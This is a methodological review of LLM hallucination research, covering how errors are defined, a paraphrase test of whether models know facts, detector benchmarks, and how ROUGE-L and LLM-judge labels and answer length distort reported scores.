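Thirty-five percent of the papers define hallucination as a confident error, the definition Kim and colleagues want everyone to adopt. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) similarly criticizes most evaluations for checking whether an answer is correct but ignoring whether the model hedged. But researchers can report hedged and confident errors separately without calling only confident errors hallucinations. The definition also fits some tasks badly. If a summary says that a company "may have" fired its director and the source mentions no such thing, the summary is unfaithful despite the hedge.

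The figures on rephrasing come from 31 of the 91 papers, because Kim and colleagues set aside 23 that define hallucination as unfaithful or self-contradictory output and 37 more that treat all wrong outputs alike. Fourteen of the 31 (15 percent of the 91) conclude that fixing the errors takes outside knowledge or retraining, at least in part. Kim and colleagues report that 11 percent of the 91 reached this conclusion without testing rephrasing, but their table lists 11 such papers, which is 12 percent. Across all 91 papers, 48 call for new knowledge, and 41 of those did not test rephrasing.

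Judging by their titles, four of those 11 papers introduce benchmarks, such as HalluLens and MedHallu, and three more measure or detect hallucination. Only the other four propose a remedy, as in *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment*. A benchmark paper could usefully report how much its scores change with the wording, but it doesn't claim an improvement that a rival remedy could explain. The coding also puts papers for which rephrasing is "not applicable" in the same category as papers that skipped it. The audit therefore supports only the narrower claim that a handful of full papers proposed a remedy for missing knowledge without checking that the knowledge was missing.

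Some of the coding is a matter of judgement. SelfCheckGPT, a detector that compares several sampled answers, is classified in the audit as reducing errors without new knowledge, but in their own experiment Kim and colleagues list it among methods that assume the model lacks the knowledge. The appendix on coding gives no rate of agreement between coders.

Rephrasing is also only one of the low-compute comparisons that matter, and the audit doesn't cover greedy decoding, answer length or token probability. Kim and colleagues coded no workshop papers, so the audit can't show whether full papers have better baselines than the short papers discussed above.

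### What 24 authors said

Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers at top conferences, who answered before learning the hypotheses. All but one said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, whether the model expresses the uncertainty or a method estimates it. Only four said they did so in their own work. Similarly, 25 of the 91 audited papers drew the distinction at least partly.

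The authors also chose the features that matter most for classifying hallucinations. Nineteen picked whether the model has the relevant knowledge, the top choice, and 18 picked whether the error comes from training or from text generation. At most half picked sensitivity to the prompt, although rephrasing a prompt is an easy way to investigate whether the model has the relevant knowledge.

These figures are rough because there were only 24 respondents. Even if the 24 were a random sample, the share of authors who make the distinction in their own work could be between about 5 and 37 percent. The appendix does not indicate how many authors were invited or whether the respondents include the audit's own co-authors, many of whom have written hallucination papers.

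### The rephrasing test and its three labels

*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an error that depends on the prompt. Mistral-7B correctly answered "Indian Ocean" when asked which ocean the Java Trench is part of. When the researchers added an instruction to be factual and precise, along with a different worked example, it answered "Pacific Ocean".

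In Kim and colleagues' test, described earlier, this error would count as a semantic illusion if any paraphrase produced the correct answer, "Indian Ocean". If none did, it would count as expressed uncertainty if the model admitted uncertainty at least once, and as a confabulation otherwise. The researchers combine each paraphrase with three instructions, such as a request for a concise answer, and five decoding settings, one greedy and four with sampling.

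They ran the test twice. The second time, they added a fourth instruction that told the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain.

| Share of errors | Three instructions | With "I don't know" added |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

The extra instruction turned nearly all the confabulations into expressed uncertainty. That label requires only one "I don't know" among 150 responses (30 paraphrases under each of five decoding settings), so the result doesn't show that the models reliably answer "I don't know" when allowed to. A developer who wanted to use the instruction would also need to know how many correct answers it suppresses.

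### How much of the recovery is luck?

A semantic illusion also needs just one correct answer, so a model that guesses will sometimes pass. Suppose it has a 5 percent chance of guessing right on each try, and the tries are independent. It then succeeds at least once in n tries with probability

1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 40 percent for 10 tries and 79 percent for 30. The full grid has 450 combinations for each question, or 600 with the fourth instruction, and at 450 success is practically certain.

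Real tries are not independent, because a model tends to give the same wrong answer to similar questions. If every error had an independent 5 percent chance of recovery with each paraphrase, the share of semantic illusions would almost double between 10 and 30 paraphrases. The labels instead settle after about ten, so luck of that kind can't be the main explanation.

Guessing among a few plausible answers is harder to rule out. Gemma 3 12B's success rate on the median semantic illusion is 17 percent, about what a model would get by choosing at random among six candidates. Such a model would succeed at least once in 84 percent of cases after 10 tries and in over 99 percent after 30, so its labels would also be fairly stable after 10. A model asked about the Java Trench has only five oceans to choose from.

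Kim and colleagues do not correct for chance. They checked that their paraphrases did not make the right answer more likely, and they report the share of paraphrases that succeed. Both steps help, but neither shows how often a guessing model would pass. One possible control is to pick a plausible wrong answer for each question, such as "Atlantic Ocean", and count the questions for which it appears at least once. If the wrong answers appear as often as the correct ones, the test is mostly measuring guesses.

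Grading errors bias the results in the same direction. If a grader wrongly accepts one answer in 200, and its mistakes are independent, it will mislabel about 14 percent of true confabulations as semantic illusions when it grades 30 answers for each.

### Stricter ways to decide what a model knows

Two other groups use stricter tests. Simhi and colleagues generate six answers to each question and keep only the questions whose answers are all right or all wrong. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, ask about each fact in four ways. Two of these reverse the question, for example by asking which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played.

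| | Answers collected | Model knows the fact if |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Up to 30 paraphrases, several instructions and decoding settings | Any answer is correct |
| Simhi and colleagues | One greedy and five sampled | All six are correct |
| Calderon and colleagues | Eight for each of four questions | More than half are correct on every question |

The distinction between missing and inaccessible knowledge holds up under the stricter rules. Simhi and colleagues took questions that three models could answer and changed the prompt to induce mistakes, for instance by adding examples with false answers. The models then got 4 to 24 percent of these questions wrong. A plain instruction to be factual fixed between 9 and 51 percent of those errors, depending on the model and the prompt, but only about 1 to 3 percent of errors on questions the models had never answered correctly. Part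 of this gap comes from the design, since a prompt had caused the first kind of error and a better prompt could undo it.

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact at all, they also gave it the original passage up to the answer. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts but could not directly recall a quarter to a third of them. Letting the models reason before answering reduced these failures to 11 or 12 percent. The much smaller Gemma 3 1B lacked 85 percent of the facts. Kim and colleagues' shares come from models with 8 and 12 billion parameters, so they probably overstate how often the strongest models lack a fact. However, facts from Wikipedia may be unusually easy to store.

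Calderon and colleagues also compared questions worded like the source with more natural versions, and found no significant effect of the wording in 104 statistical tests. A paraphrase can still change the answer to an individual question, but on average rewording does not make questions easier. When researchers rephrase only the questions a model got wrong, they count answers that become correct but miss those that would have become wrong. A fair test would also rephrase the questions the model got right.

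Even a rare success may reflect real knowledge. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes correct answers among a model's least likely outputs, and reports that training the model on its own rare successes made recall reliable. A model may also know an answer that it repeatedly fails to give. *Inside-Out* (2025) documents cases where a model's scores ranked the correct answer above the wrong ones, but the model practically never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Kim and colleagues allow for this by treating their confabulation rate as an upper limit on the facts a model can't retrieve.

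### Fourteen methods, by type of error

Kim and colleagues next re-evaluated 14 published methods on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with no documents in the prompt unless the method supplied them. The methods' original authors ran the experiments, and at least one inventor of each method is a co-author of the paper. This matters because critics often run other people's methods badly.

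Seven of the detectors estimate uncertainty. The table gives their average results for each type of error. "Corrected" means the share of flagged errors that a method turned into right answers.

| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, three instructions | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Missed, "I don't know" added | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Corrected, three instructions | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
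| Corrected, "I don't know" added | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

The clearest result is that these methods correct semantic illusions far more often than confabulations. The detection results are less certain. When the models were told they could say "I don't know", the detectors missed half of the remaining confabulations and 36 percent of the semantic illusions. But the miss rates varied widely between detectors, with standard deviations of 34 and 25 points, and only 4 percent of the errors were confabulations. Without that instruction, the detectors missed both types about equally often.

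It is not surprising that the detectors miss a third of the semantic illusions. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) describes models that answer wrongly with high certainty even though they can give the right answer, and a detector that looks for uncertainty has little signal to use in such cases.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that detectors respond too much to expressed uncertainty, which they do not count as hallucination. On their hallucination scale from 0 to 1, the seven detectors gave these cases the highest average score, 0.61, against 0.54 for confabulations and 0.43 for semantic illusions. But the label applies to the question, not to the answer that the detector scores. A model may confidently give a false answer to the original question and say "I don't know" to one paraphrase. Under the rules above, that is expressed uncertainty, so flagging the false answer counts as a mistake,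 though most users would say the detector was right. To support the conclusion, the researchers would have to count only cases in which the scored answer itself expresses uncertainty.

The correction gap has a related problem. An error counts as a semantic illusion if the model answered the question correctly under at least one other prompt, and as a confabulation if it never did. Almost any change to the model's output will therefore fix more semantic illusions than confabulations. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods never see the paraphrases, and that the gap also appears for methods that don't use paraphrasing. This rules out a leak from the labels to the methods, but a method that shuffled the model's answers at random would probably show the same gap.

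The 14 methods do not include plain re-asking, the obvious baseline. The 30 percent correction rate is higher than the success rate of a single new paraphrase, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The first is an average over the semantic illusions a method flagged, and the second is a median over all of them. The paper criticises others for skipping the rephrasing test, so it should include that test in its own results.

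A realistic version of this baseline needs a rule for choosing among the answers. A researcher could ask ten paraphrases of every question, keep the most common answer, and report how many wrong answers this corrects and how many correct answers it replaces with wrong ones. With such low success rates, the vote would often produce the same wrong answer as before. The new method would then have outperformed a fair baseline, which would make the paper stronger.

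Methods that bring in outside knowledge were the only group to correct a substantial share of confabulations, about 20 percent. They also corrected many semantic illusions. Retrieval, in which a system looks up documents and adds them to the prompt, can therefore still be a useful remedy. But without a rephrasing test, it is unclear whether the lookup was necessary or whether the model lacked the fact. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) reports that different paraphrases can retrieve different documents, so a fair comparison would rephrase the questions both with and without retrieval.

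Kim and colleagues also suggest that signals from a model's internal activations are the most promising kind of uncertainty for detecting confabulations. That comparison includes four methods that read activations and two that use uncertainty in the model's words, with one method in both groups. The result is a reason to test more methods, but these are too few to rank the two approaches.

### What a title search misses

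Huang's review, from November 2026, covers 116 works, including some central ones that a search for "hallucination" in titles misses. One is DoLa, an ICLR 2024 method that chooses tokens by comparing the predictions of a model's final layer with those of an earlier layer. Its title refers to better "factuality" instead.

DoLa also reports a large gain on open-ended TruthfulQA questions, where its method raised the share of LLaMA-33B's answers that were both true and informative from 31.7 to 49.1 percent. But the share that were true fell from 62.5 to 56.4 percent, while the share that were informative rose from 69.0 to 92.4 percent. The original model had often avoided saying anything useful, so whether the method helped depends on whether a user prefers silence or an answer.

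Huang gives another example from RARR, a system that looks up evidence and revises a draft. The RARR paper compared it with an older editor, EFEC, and gave both the same evidence, so better retrieval could not explain the result. On drafts answering questions from Natural Questions, EFEC raised the score for support by evidence by 12.9 points and RARR raised it by 8.0. But EFEC preserved the draft's original intent in only 16 percent of cases, compared with 90 percent for RARR. Reporting only support by evidence would have made EFEC look like the better editor, although RARR is better for most purposes.

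The review can't show how common such problems are, because Huang chose works that document their mechanisms, with an emphasis on steering, and did not keep the counts needed to reconstruct the screening. Of its 48 works on changing a model's internal states, 29 date from 2026, but this isn't evidence of growth in the field. According to the review's appendix, the counts describe only the selected works. Many of these works are also recent preprints, so the review isn't a sample of full conference papers.

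### When the benchmark decides the score

Reviewers may also accept a weak comparison because two scores have the same name. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) classify benchmarks for hallucination detection by how the errors arose, which kinds of error the labels distinguish, and whether annotators judged whole answers, single claims or stretches of text. RAGTruth, for instance, contains errors that models made while working from documents. PsiloQA contains errors provoked by withholding context the model needed, and HaluEval contains false answers that a model was instructed to write. A detector that does well on HaluEval may have learned to recognise deliberate falsehoods, which may not resemble ordinary mistakes.

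*Mycelium* is a meta-study that compares study designs. Belikova and Rykov did not rerun any detectors, so their work does not show how far published scores would fall on another benchmark. Their one experiment examined how marked text is scored, using 154 English answers from the Mu-SHROOM shared task and 1,665 sets of marks by human annotators. They treated one annotator's marks as a detector's output and scored them against two references built from the other annotators' marks. The majority reference keeps characters that more than half of the others marked, and the union keeps characters that any of them marked.

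| Metric | Against the majority | Against the union |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match of marked passages (F1) | 0.288 | 0.071 |
| Overlap in characters (intersection over union) | 0.561 | 0.462 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 |

The human marks are the same in every cell, yet the scores range from 0.07 to 0.75. Belikova and Rykov proposed Span Coverage F1 themselves. It gives full credit to a mark that lies entirely inside a reference passage, on the grounds that annotators often agree on an error but disagree about where it begins and ends. In 22 percent of the pairs of annotators who marked different text, one annotator's marks lay inside the other's.

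The new metric is easy to game. Belikova and Rykov show that marking a single character in each reference passage gives a perfect score of 1.0 while covering 3 percent of the hallucinated text. They recommend reporting the metric together with a measure of overlap.

The system by Hong, Markchom and colleagues averaged an overlap of 0.53 on the Mu-SHROOM shared task, only slightly below the 0.561 that a human annotator reaches against the majority. The comparison is rough, because the human figure covers only English and the organisers may have combined the annotations differently. But teams competing for a few more points of overlap may already be close to the limit set by disagreement among the annotators.

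## Detectors graded by word overlap

To test a detector on short factual questions, researchers usually use a dataset that pairs each question with a short reference answer. A model answers each question, and an automatic rule labels the answer correct or hallucinated by comparing it with the reference. The detector scores the answer without seeing the reference. Researchers then compute the detector's AUROC from its scores and the rule's labels, so a rule that mislabels answers can make a poor detector look good.

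Many papers have used ROUGE-L as the rule. Chin-Yew Lin designed the ROUGE family of metrics in 2004 to grade summaries. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between. If that sequence has L words, the answer m words and the reference r words, the score is

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + r)

This is the harmonic mean of L/m and L/r. A common rule labels an answer as hallucinated if it scores below 0.3.

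*The Illusion of Progress* gives the example of a model asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The reference answer is "1813", and the model replies, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reply has twelve words, the reference has one, and they share one word, so the score is 2/13, or 0.15, and the rule labels a correct answer as hallucinated. With a one-word reference, every answer of six or more words fails. But if a television season had 24 episodes, the wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 and passes, because it shares one of its two words with the reference "24 episodes".

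The cutoff varies between papers. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) lists four detector papers from 2024 that used ROUGE-L with cutoffs of 0.3 or 0.5, some alongside other similarity measures. The paper that introduced the Eigenscore detector required a score above 0.5, and "It was 1813" fails that test too. But the best-known paper on semantic entropy, published in *Nature* in 2024, used GPT-4 to compare its sentence-length answers with the references, so criticism of ROUGE does not apply to those results.

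### Six detectors under two sets of labels

In *The Illusion of Progress* (EMNLP 2025), Janiak and colleagues scored the same detectors twice, once against ROUGE-L labels with a cutoff of 0.3 and once against labels from GPT-4o-mini as a judge. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open (drawn from Natural Questions), TriviaQA and SQuAD. For each question, a model gave one answer for grading and ten more for the detectors that need multiple samples.

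Two of the six detectors, perplexity and semantic entropy, appeared earlier. Length-normalised entropy averages the model's uncertainty per token over the ten samples. Eigenscore measures how widely the samples' internal representations are spread. LogDet and eRank measure a similar spread among the tokens of a single answer, and eRank is the researchers' own adaptation. The models received no example answers. Each table cell gives the AUROC under ROUGE labels and then under the judge's labels. The last row uses the answer's length in tokens as the score.

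| Detector | Llama, mean of three datasets | Mistral, mean of three datasets | Mistral, NQ-Open only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 → 0.725 | 0.737 → 0.570 | 0.852 → 0.584 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 → 0.617 | 0.679 → 0.633 | 0.718 → 0.645 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 → 0.760 | 0.782 → 0.712 | 0.836 → 0.729 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 → 0.686 | 0.817 → 0.656 | 0.873 → 0.669 |
| eRank | 0.765 → 0.638 | 0.765 → 0.611 | 0.925 → 0.678 |
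| LogDet | 0.545 → 0.520 | 0.678 → 0.544 | 0.628 → 0.508 |
| Answer length | 0.790 → 0.643 | 0.908 → 0.644 | 0.934 → 0.634 |

When answers are labeled by ROUGE, counting tokens detects hallucinations better on average than all six detectors for both models, because ROUGE gives long answers low scores whether or not they are true. Eigenscore and eRank rise with length (correlations between 0.76 and 0.89), so they do well against labels that depend on length.

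Changing the labels also changes which method scores higher. On average, Eigenscore beats semantic entropy for both models under ROUGE labels but loses to it under the judge's labels. The same reversal happens when the models see five example answers first. If the judge is more accurate than ROUGE, a researcher relying on ROUGE labels would have picked the worse of the two methods. This matters more than the general fall in scores, because a benchmark that overrated every method equally would still rank them correctly.

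In eight of the 36 pairs of scores (six detectors, three datasets and two models), the score is higher under the judge, and seven of those eight are with Llama. Semantic entropy on TriviaQA, for example, rises from 0.769 to 0.832 with Llama.

### Where the 45.9 percent comes from

The abstract reports drops in performance of up to 45.9 percent. That figure is for perplexity as a detector with Mistral on NQ-Open, where AUROC falls from 0.852 to 0.584. The drop is 26.8 percentage points, or 31.5 percent of the higher score. The abstract's 45.9 percent comes from dividing the drop by the lower score.

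| Compared with | Calculation | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| The new, lower score | 0.268 / 0.584 | 45.9% |
| The original score | 0.268 / 0.852 | 31% |
| The original margin above chance | 0.268 / 0.352 | 76% |

The headline figure is miscalculated by the usual convention, which measures a fall from its starting value and gives 31 percent. The paper calculates such falls inconsistently, reporting eRank's average fall with Llama, from 0.765 to 0.638, as 20.2 percent in one table and 16.7 percent in another. The collapse is still real, and 31 percent makes it look too small, because an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Perplexity lost about three quarters of its apparent advantage over guessing.

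Mistral's result on NQ-Open is also the worst case. The model tended to write full sentences although the prompt asked for brief answers, and ROUGE marked only 7.8 percent of its answers as correct, compared with 39.0 percent for the judge. With five example answers in the prompt, Llama's answers became short enough that ROUGE and the judge marked nearly the same share as correct, 28.1 and 29.2 percent. Perplexity's average score with Llama was then 0.78 under both. Mistral improved less, and its perplexity score on NQ-Open still fell from 0.804 under ROUGE to 0.632 under the judge. How much ROUGE inflates a published score therefore depends on how wordy the model's answers were, which readers can check if the paper prints some of them.

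The direction of the scores is also odd. Perplexity is supposed to be higher for hallucinated answers, but the paper reports a correlation of −0.42 between perplexity and length for Mistral, so its long answers tended to have low perplexity. Since ROUGE labels the long answers as hallucinated, perplexity should have done badly against those labels. Yet none of the paper's AUROC values is below 0.5, which suggests that the researchers reversed any score that pointed the wrong way. If they did so here, the 0.852 belongs to a detector that flags the answers Mistral was most confident about, which would be of no practical use. The correlation may come from answers to a different prompt, so this is only a suspicion, which the researchers could easily settle by reporting which scores they reversed.

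### Two hundred answers checked by people

The case against ROUGE depends on the judge being better. To check this, Janiak and colleagues had three people label each of 200 Mistral answers to NQ-Open questions. The annotators agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The judge's labels had a kappa of 0.72 with the human labels, while ROUGE's had 0.14. The published rates fit a sample of 70 hallucinated and 130 correct answers. Both labelers caught 67 of the 70 hallucinations. ROUGE also flagged 100 of the 130 correct answers, and the judge flagged 24. (A passage in the paper describes ROUGE as precise but prone to missing hallucinations, the opposite of what its own table shows.)

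However, these 200 answers were not typical. The researchers deliberately included many cases in which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, to study how ROUGE fails. This was a sensible way to find examples, but it makes the sample a poor basis for estimating error rates. In the human sample, 40 percent of the answers that ROUGE flagged were really hallucinated. Over all the answers to the three datasets, the judge confirmed about 63 percent of ROUGE's flags for Mistral and 73 percent for Llama. ROUGE is therefore probably a good deal more accurate on ordinary answers than the human sample suggests, though about a quarter or more of its flags are still wrong. The judge's kappa of 0.72 comes from the same sample, so it could be too low or too high for ordinary answers. A random sample of 200 answers would have given usable estimates for both ROUGE and the judge.

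When the prompt contained no example answers, ROUGE had a higher AUROC against the judge's labels than four other automatic metrics (BLEU, BERTScore, SummaC and UniEval) for both models. BERTScore did worse than ROUGE even though it uses a neural network to compare the meanings of words, which might help it handle paraphrase. ROUGE's AUROC was 0.88 for Llama and 0.83 for Mistral. These values are fairly high and don't depend on a cutoff, which suggests that part of ROUGE's trouble is the cutoff of 0.3.

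### Answer length as a detector

Janiak and colleagues then tested how well length predicts hallucination when the judge supplies the labels. They tried three scores: the length of the graded answer, the average length of the ten samples, and the standard deviation of the samples' lengths. The table gives mean AUROC over the three datasets when the prompt included five example answers.

| Score | Llama | Mistral |
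|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of the answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of the samples | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Spread of the samples' lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |

The paper concludes that length rivals or exceeds sophisticated detectors such as semantic entropy. This is fair for Eigenscore, since one of the length scores beats it with each model, but no length score beats semantic entropy on average. A length score beats semantic entropy in one of the twelve combinations of model, dataset and prompt, by 0.705 to 0.698, and ties with it in another.

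The comparison also favors length by testing three scores based on it. The spread of lengths is the best of the three with Llama and the worst with Mistral, so someone who had to choose one score in advance couldn't count on choosing the best. The two stronger scores also need ten extra answers, as semantic entropy does. Only the length of the graded answer takes almost no extra computation, and it trails semantic entropy by 0.10 with Llama and 0.04 with Mistral.

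Refusals may explain some of length's success at detecting hallucinations. Llama declined 924 of the 4,150 SQuAD questions when given examples, and the researchers count every refusal as a hallucination. "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is much longer than "Paris", so counting tokens easily separates the two. Recomputing the scores without refusals would show how much they matter. They can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral declined only 11 of its TriviaQA questions and length still had an AUROC of 0.73 there.

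In a separate experiment, the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without changing the content. On NQ-Open, AUROC under ROUGE labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions. This confirms that length alone can change the score, although real models don't pad their answers this way.

A workshop paper and a short paper had raised the central objection before the full conference paper that made it widely known. The workshop paper, *On a Spurious Interaction Between Uncertainty Scores and Answer Evaluation Metrics* (2024), found that response length falsely raised the results of detectors sensitive to it, such as the probability of the whole answer. Santilli and colleagues followed with the short paper, which gave the proof described earlier and tested seven ways to label answers, using four datasets, four models and eight detectors. LLM judges had the least length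 bias of the seven.

### How good are the judges?

When a judge replaces ROUGE, the result can depend on whether it grades faithfulness to the reference or factual correctness. The earlier answer about *Pride and Prejudice* correctly names Jane Austen, but her name does not appear in the reference, "1813". A judge of faithfulness would therefore flag the answer, while a judge of factual correctness would accept it.

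Valjakka and colleagues tested what difference this makes. They took 300 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (which requires combining facts) and TruthfulQA, and collected answers from Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. One person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, looking up claims the reference answer did not settle. A second person independently labelled 300 of them, and the two sets of labels agreed with a kappa of 0.81.

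Seven models then judged the answers under different prompts. One prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or fails to support, and barred outside knowledge. Another counted only claims that contradict the reference or themselves, or that give a false specific detail, and stated that a claim is not a hallucination merely because it is absent from the reference. The table shows the range of kappa across the three models that produced the answers.

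| Labeler | Faithfulness prompt | Factual prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69–0.74 | 0.71–0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02–0.31 | 0.62–0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19–0.53 | 0.63–0.77 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.39–0.59 | 0.60–0.69 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.38–0.57 | 0.50–0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.38 | 0.43–0.61 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.23–0.37 | 0.22–0.47 |

| Labeler without a prompt | Kappa |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, tuned cutoff | 0.35–0.47 |
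| BERTScore, tuned cutoff | 0.32–0.49 |
| Entailment model, standard cutoff | 0.03–0.05 |

An entailment model predicts whether one text follows from another, and here it checked whether the answer followed from the reference. Almost no full sentence follows from a reference that is a single word or name, so the model flagged nearly every answer.

Being more capable didn't make a judge more reliable when it was given the wrong instruction. GPT-5.4 followed the faithfulness prompt so literally that it flagged 144 of Mistral's 147 correct answers. With that prompt, it agreed with the human labels less than ROUGE did for all three answering models. With the factual prompt, its false alarms on Mistral's answers fell to 40. Claude Opus 4.7's results barely changed between the prompts, apparently because it read the faithfulness prompt loosely.

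The factual prompt was also longer and included a decision tree, so Valjakka and colleagues wrote a short factual prompt and a structured faithfulness prompt to separate the effect of the definition from that of the format. Over all 900 answers, GPT-5-mini had a kappa of 0.71 with the short factual prompt and 0.74 with the structured one. The faithfulness prompts gave 0.41 and 0.31. The definition affected agreement far more than the format did. In another test, the researchers removed the extra details from answers, and the false-alarm rate under the faithfulness prompt dropped from 53 to 23 percent.

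Some of this improvement comes from the study's design. The human annotators' instructions were to judge factual correctness, and the factual prompt closely repeats them. If the annotators had graded faithfulness to the reference, the faithfulness prompt would probably have done better. The study therefore doesn't show that either definition is better. It does show that a benchmark described as measuring one can actually measure the other, depending on a few words in a prompt that papers often leave in an appendix.

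The judge in *The Illusion of Progress* probably avoids the worst of this. Its prompt includes an example answer that adds true details about a film role to the actor's name and is marked correct. But the paper counts "I am not sure" as a hallucination, while Valjakka and colleagues do not, so their agreement figures can't validate its labels for such answers.

ROUGE also fails differently in the two studies. With a cutoff of 0.3, it mostly flagged correct answers. When Valjakka and colleagues tuned the cutoff to match the human labels, the best values were between 0.03 and 0.07, low enough to accept the twelve-word answer about *Pride and Prejudice*. ROUGE then mostly missed hallucinations, because a wrong answer also shares a few words with the reference. Tuning removes some errors, but no cutoff brought ROUGE close to the better judges.

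Answer length also affects the judges. With the factual prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the human annotator on 4 to 5 percent of answers up to 32 tokens long and on 18 to 19 percent of complete answers with 96 tokens or more. Long answers contain more details to check, and people also find them harder, although the second annotator's agreement fell less. If the judges' extra errors on long answers are mainly false alarms, they will still inflate the scores of detectors that respond to length. These judges' false alarms and misses are roughly balanced overall, which is reassuring, but the inflation depends on the balance among long answers.

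Valjakka and colleagues graded labelers and did not rescore any detectors, so their results don't show how much a ranking of detectors would change between prompts. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) replaced a Llama judge with a Qwen judge on three tasks, and their comparison of detectors stayed stable. On long answers, Qwen flagged fewer responses but ranked the responses in much the same order as Llama did. Someone should repeat the check with two prompts that define hallucination differently, which is a bigger change than switching the model.

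### Metrics that agree for the wrong reason

In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared a wider range of automatic labelers, mainly for dialogue systems that answer from a given text, with existing human labels on five sets of responses. GPT-4 had the best average, at 0.74, followed by a combination of several metrics at 0.72. A consistency score from UniEval, a trained evaluator, averaged 0.50, about what random scores would get.

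The averages are not directly comparable. GPT-4 gives yes-or-no labels, so its figure is an F1 score weighted by class, while the figures for the combination and for UniEval are areas under a precision-recall curve. On the question-answering data, GPT-4 scored lower (0.66) than a metric that compares the answer's meaning with the source text (0.83). The comparison does not include ROUGE, so the study supports using a strong judge in general but provides little evidence about ROUGE.

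Its most useful result is that UniEval's consistency score and the meaning-based metric flagged every response on two of the dialogue datasets. Most of those responses really were hallucinated, so the two metrics were usually right and overlapped heavily with more accurate labelers. Cheung's evaluation has the same problem because it lacks a baseline that accepts every response. In both cases, comparison with a rule that always gives the same answer would reveal the problem.

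Kulkarni and colleagues also used the metrics to compare 37 models, ranging from 125 million to 70 billion parameters, on two datasets. These answers had no human labels, so the comparison shows where the metrics conflict but not which is right. Some Gemma models, for instance, often declined to answer, and got good marks for this from GPT-4 but poor ones from the meaning-based metric. The effect of model size was significant on both datasets for five of the nine metrics, including GPT-4's labels, but on only one dataset for the other four.

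By contrast, how the model chose tokens had a significant effect on all nine metrics for one dataset and eight for the other. Greedy decoding and beam search, which looks for a probable sequence of tokens, produced fewer hallucinations than sampling. This finding is more reliable than the one about size because it barely depends on the labeler. It also supports using greedy decoding as a baseline for mitigation methods.

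### When length predicts an error

Long answers may contain more errors simply because they make more claims. If each claim has a 5 percent chance of being false, independently of the others, an answer with two claims has about a 10 percent chance of containing a falsehood, and one with ten claims has about a 40 percent chance. Length then predicts which answers contain an error, but not which claims are false. That may be useful for a system that sends risky answers to a human reviewer, but it isn't enough for a paper that claims to detect what a model doesn't know.

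*HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) reports one of the strongest results for length. Six models described 856 chest X-rays in response to three kinds of request, producing 15,408 outputs. Length alone predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.782 overall and 0.908 for the best single model. But the kinds of request differed greatly in difficulty and in the length of the answers. Answers to yes-or-no questions about a particular finding averaged 299 characters, while diagnoses averaged 1,876. The five models that generate free text hallucinated in 21 to 65 percent of the yes-or-no answers and in 97 to 99 percent of the diagnoses. As with Cherif's pooled datasets, much of the overall AUROC must come from length distinguishing the kinds of request.

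Wang and Li did the right check and calculated the score for each kind of request.

| Request | AUROC of length |
|---|---|
| Offer a diagnosis | 0.789 |
| Describe all findings | 0.645 |
| Is a particular finding present? | 0.449 |

For the yes-or-no questions, length did slightly worse than chance. The 0.789 for diagnoses needs a further check because it pools the six models. One of these, BiomedCLIP, returns a short list of matching labels instead of writing text, and its outputs average 128 characters. It hallucinated in 79 percent of cases, less often than the other models, and produced about two thirds of all the outputs without hallucinations for this request. Based on the rates in the paper, a rule that flags every output except BiomedCLIP's would have an AUROC of about 0.77, so length adds very little. The scores for single models avoid this problem but mix the three kinds of request,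 so the fairest test would cover one model and one kind of request at a time.

Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 uncertainty scores on four tasks with three models, and used token count as a baseline. They examined length in detail on RAGTruth, where people had marked unsupported statements in answers based on documents. For Llama-2-13B, the share of answers with a hallucination rose from 27 percent in the shortest fifth to 85 percent in the longest. Token count had an AUROC of 0.75, better than any of the 46 uncertainty scores for that model. Because people labeled the hallucinations, neither ROUGE nor an LLM judge can have caused the link between length and hallucination.

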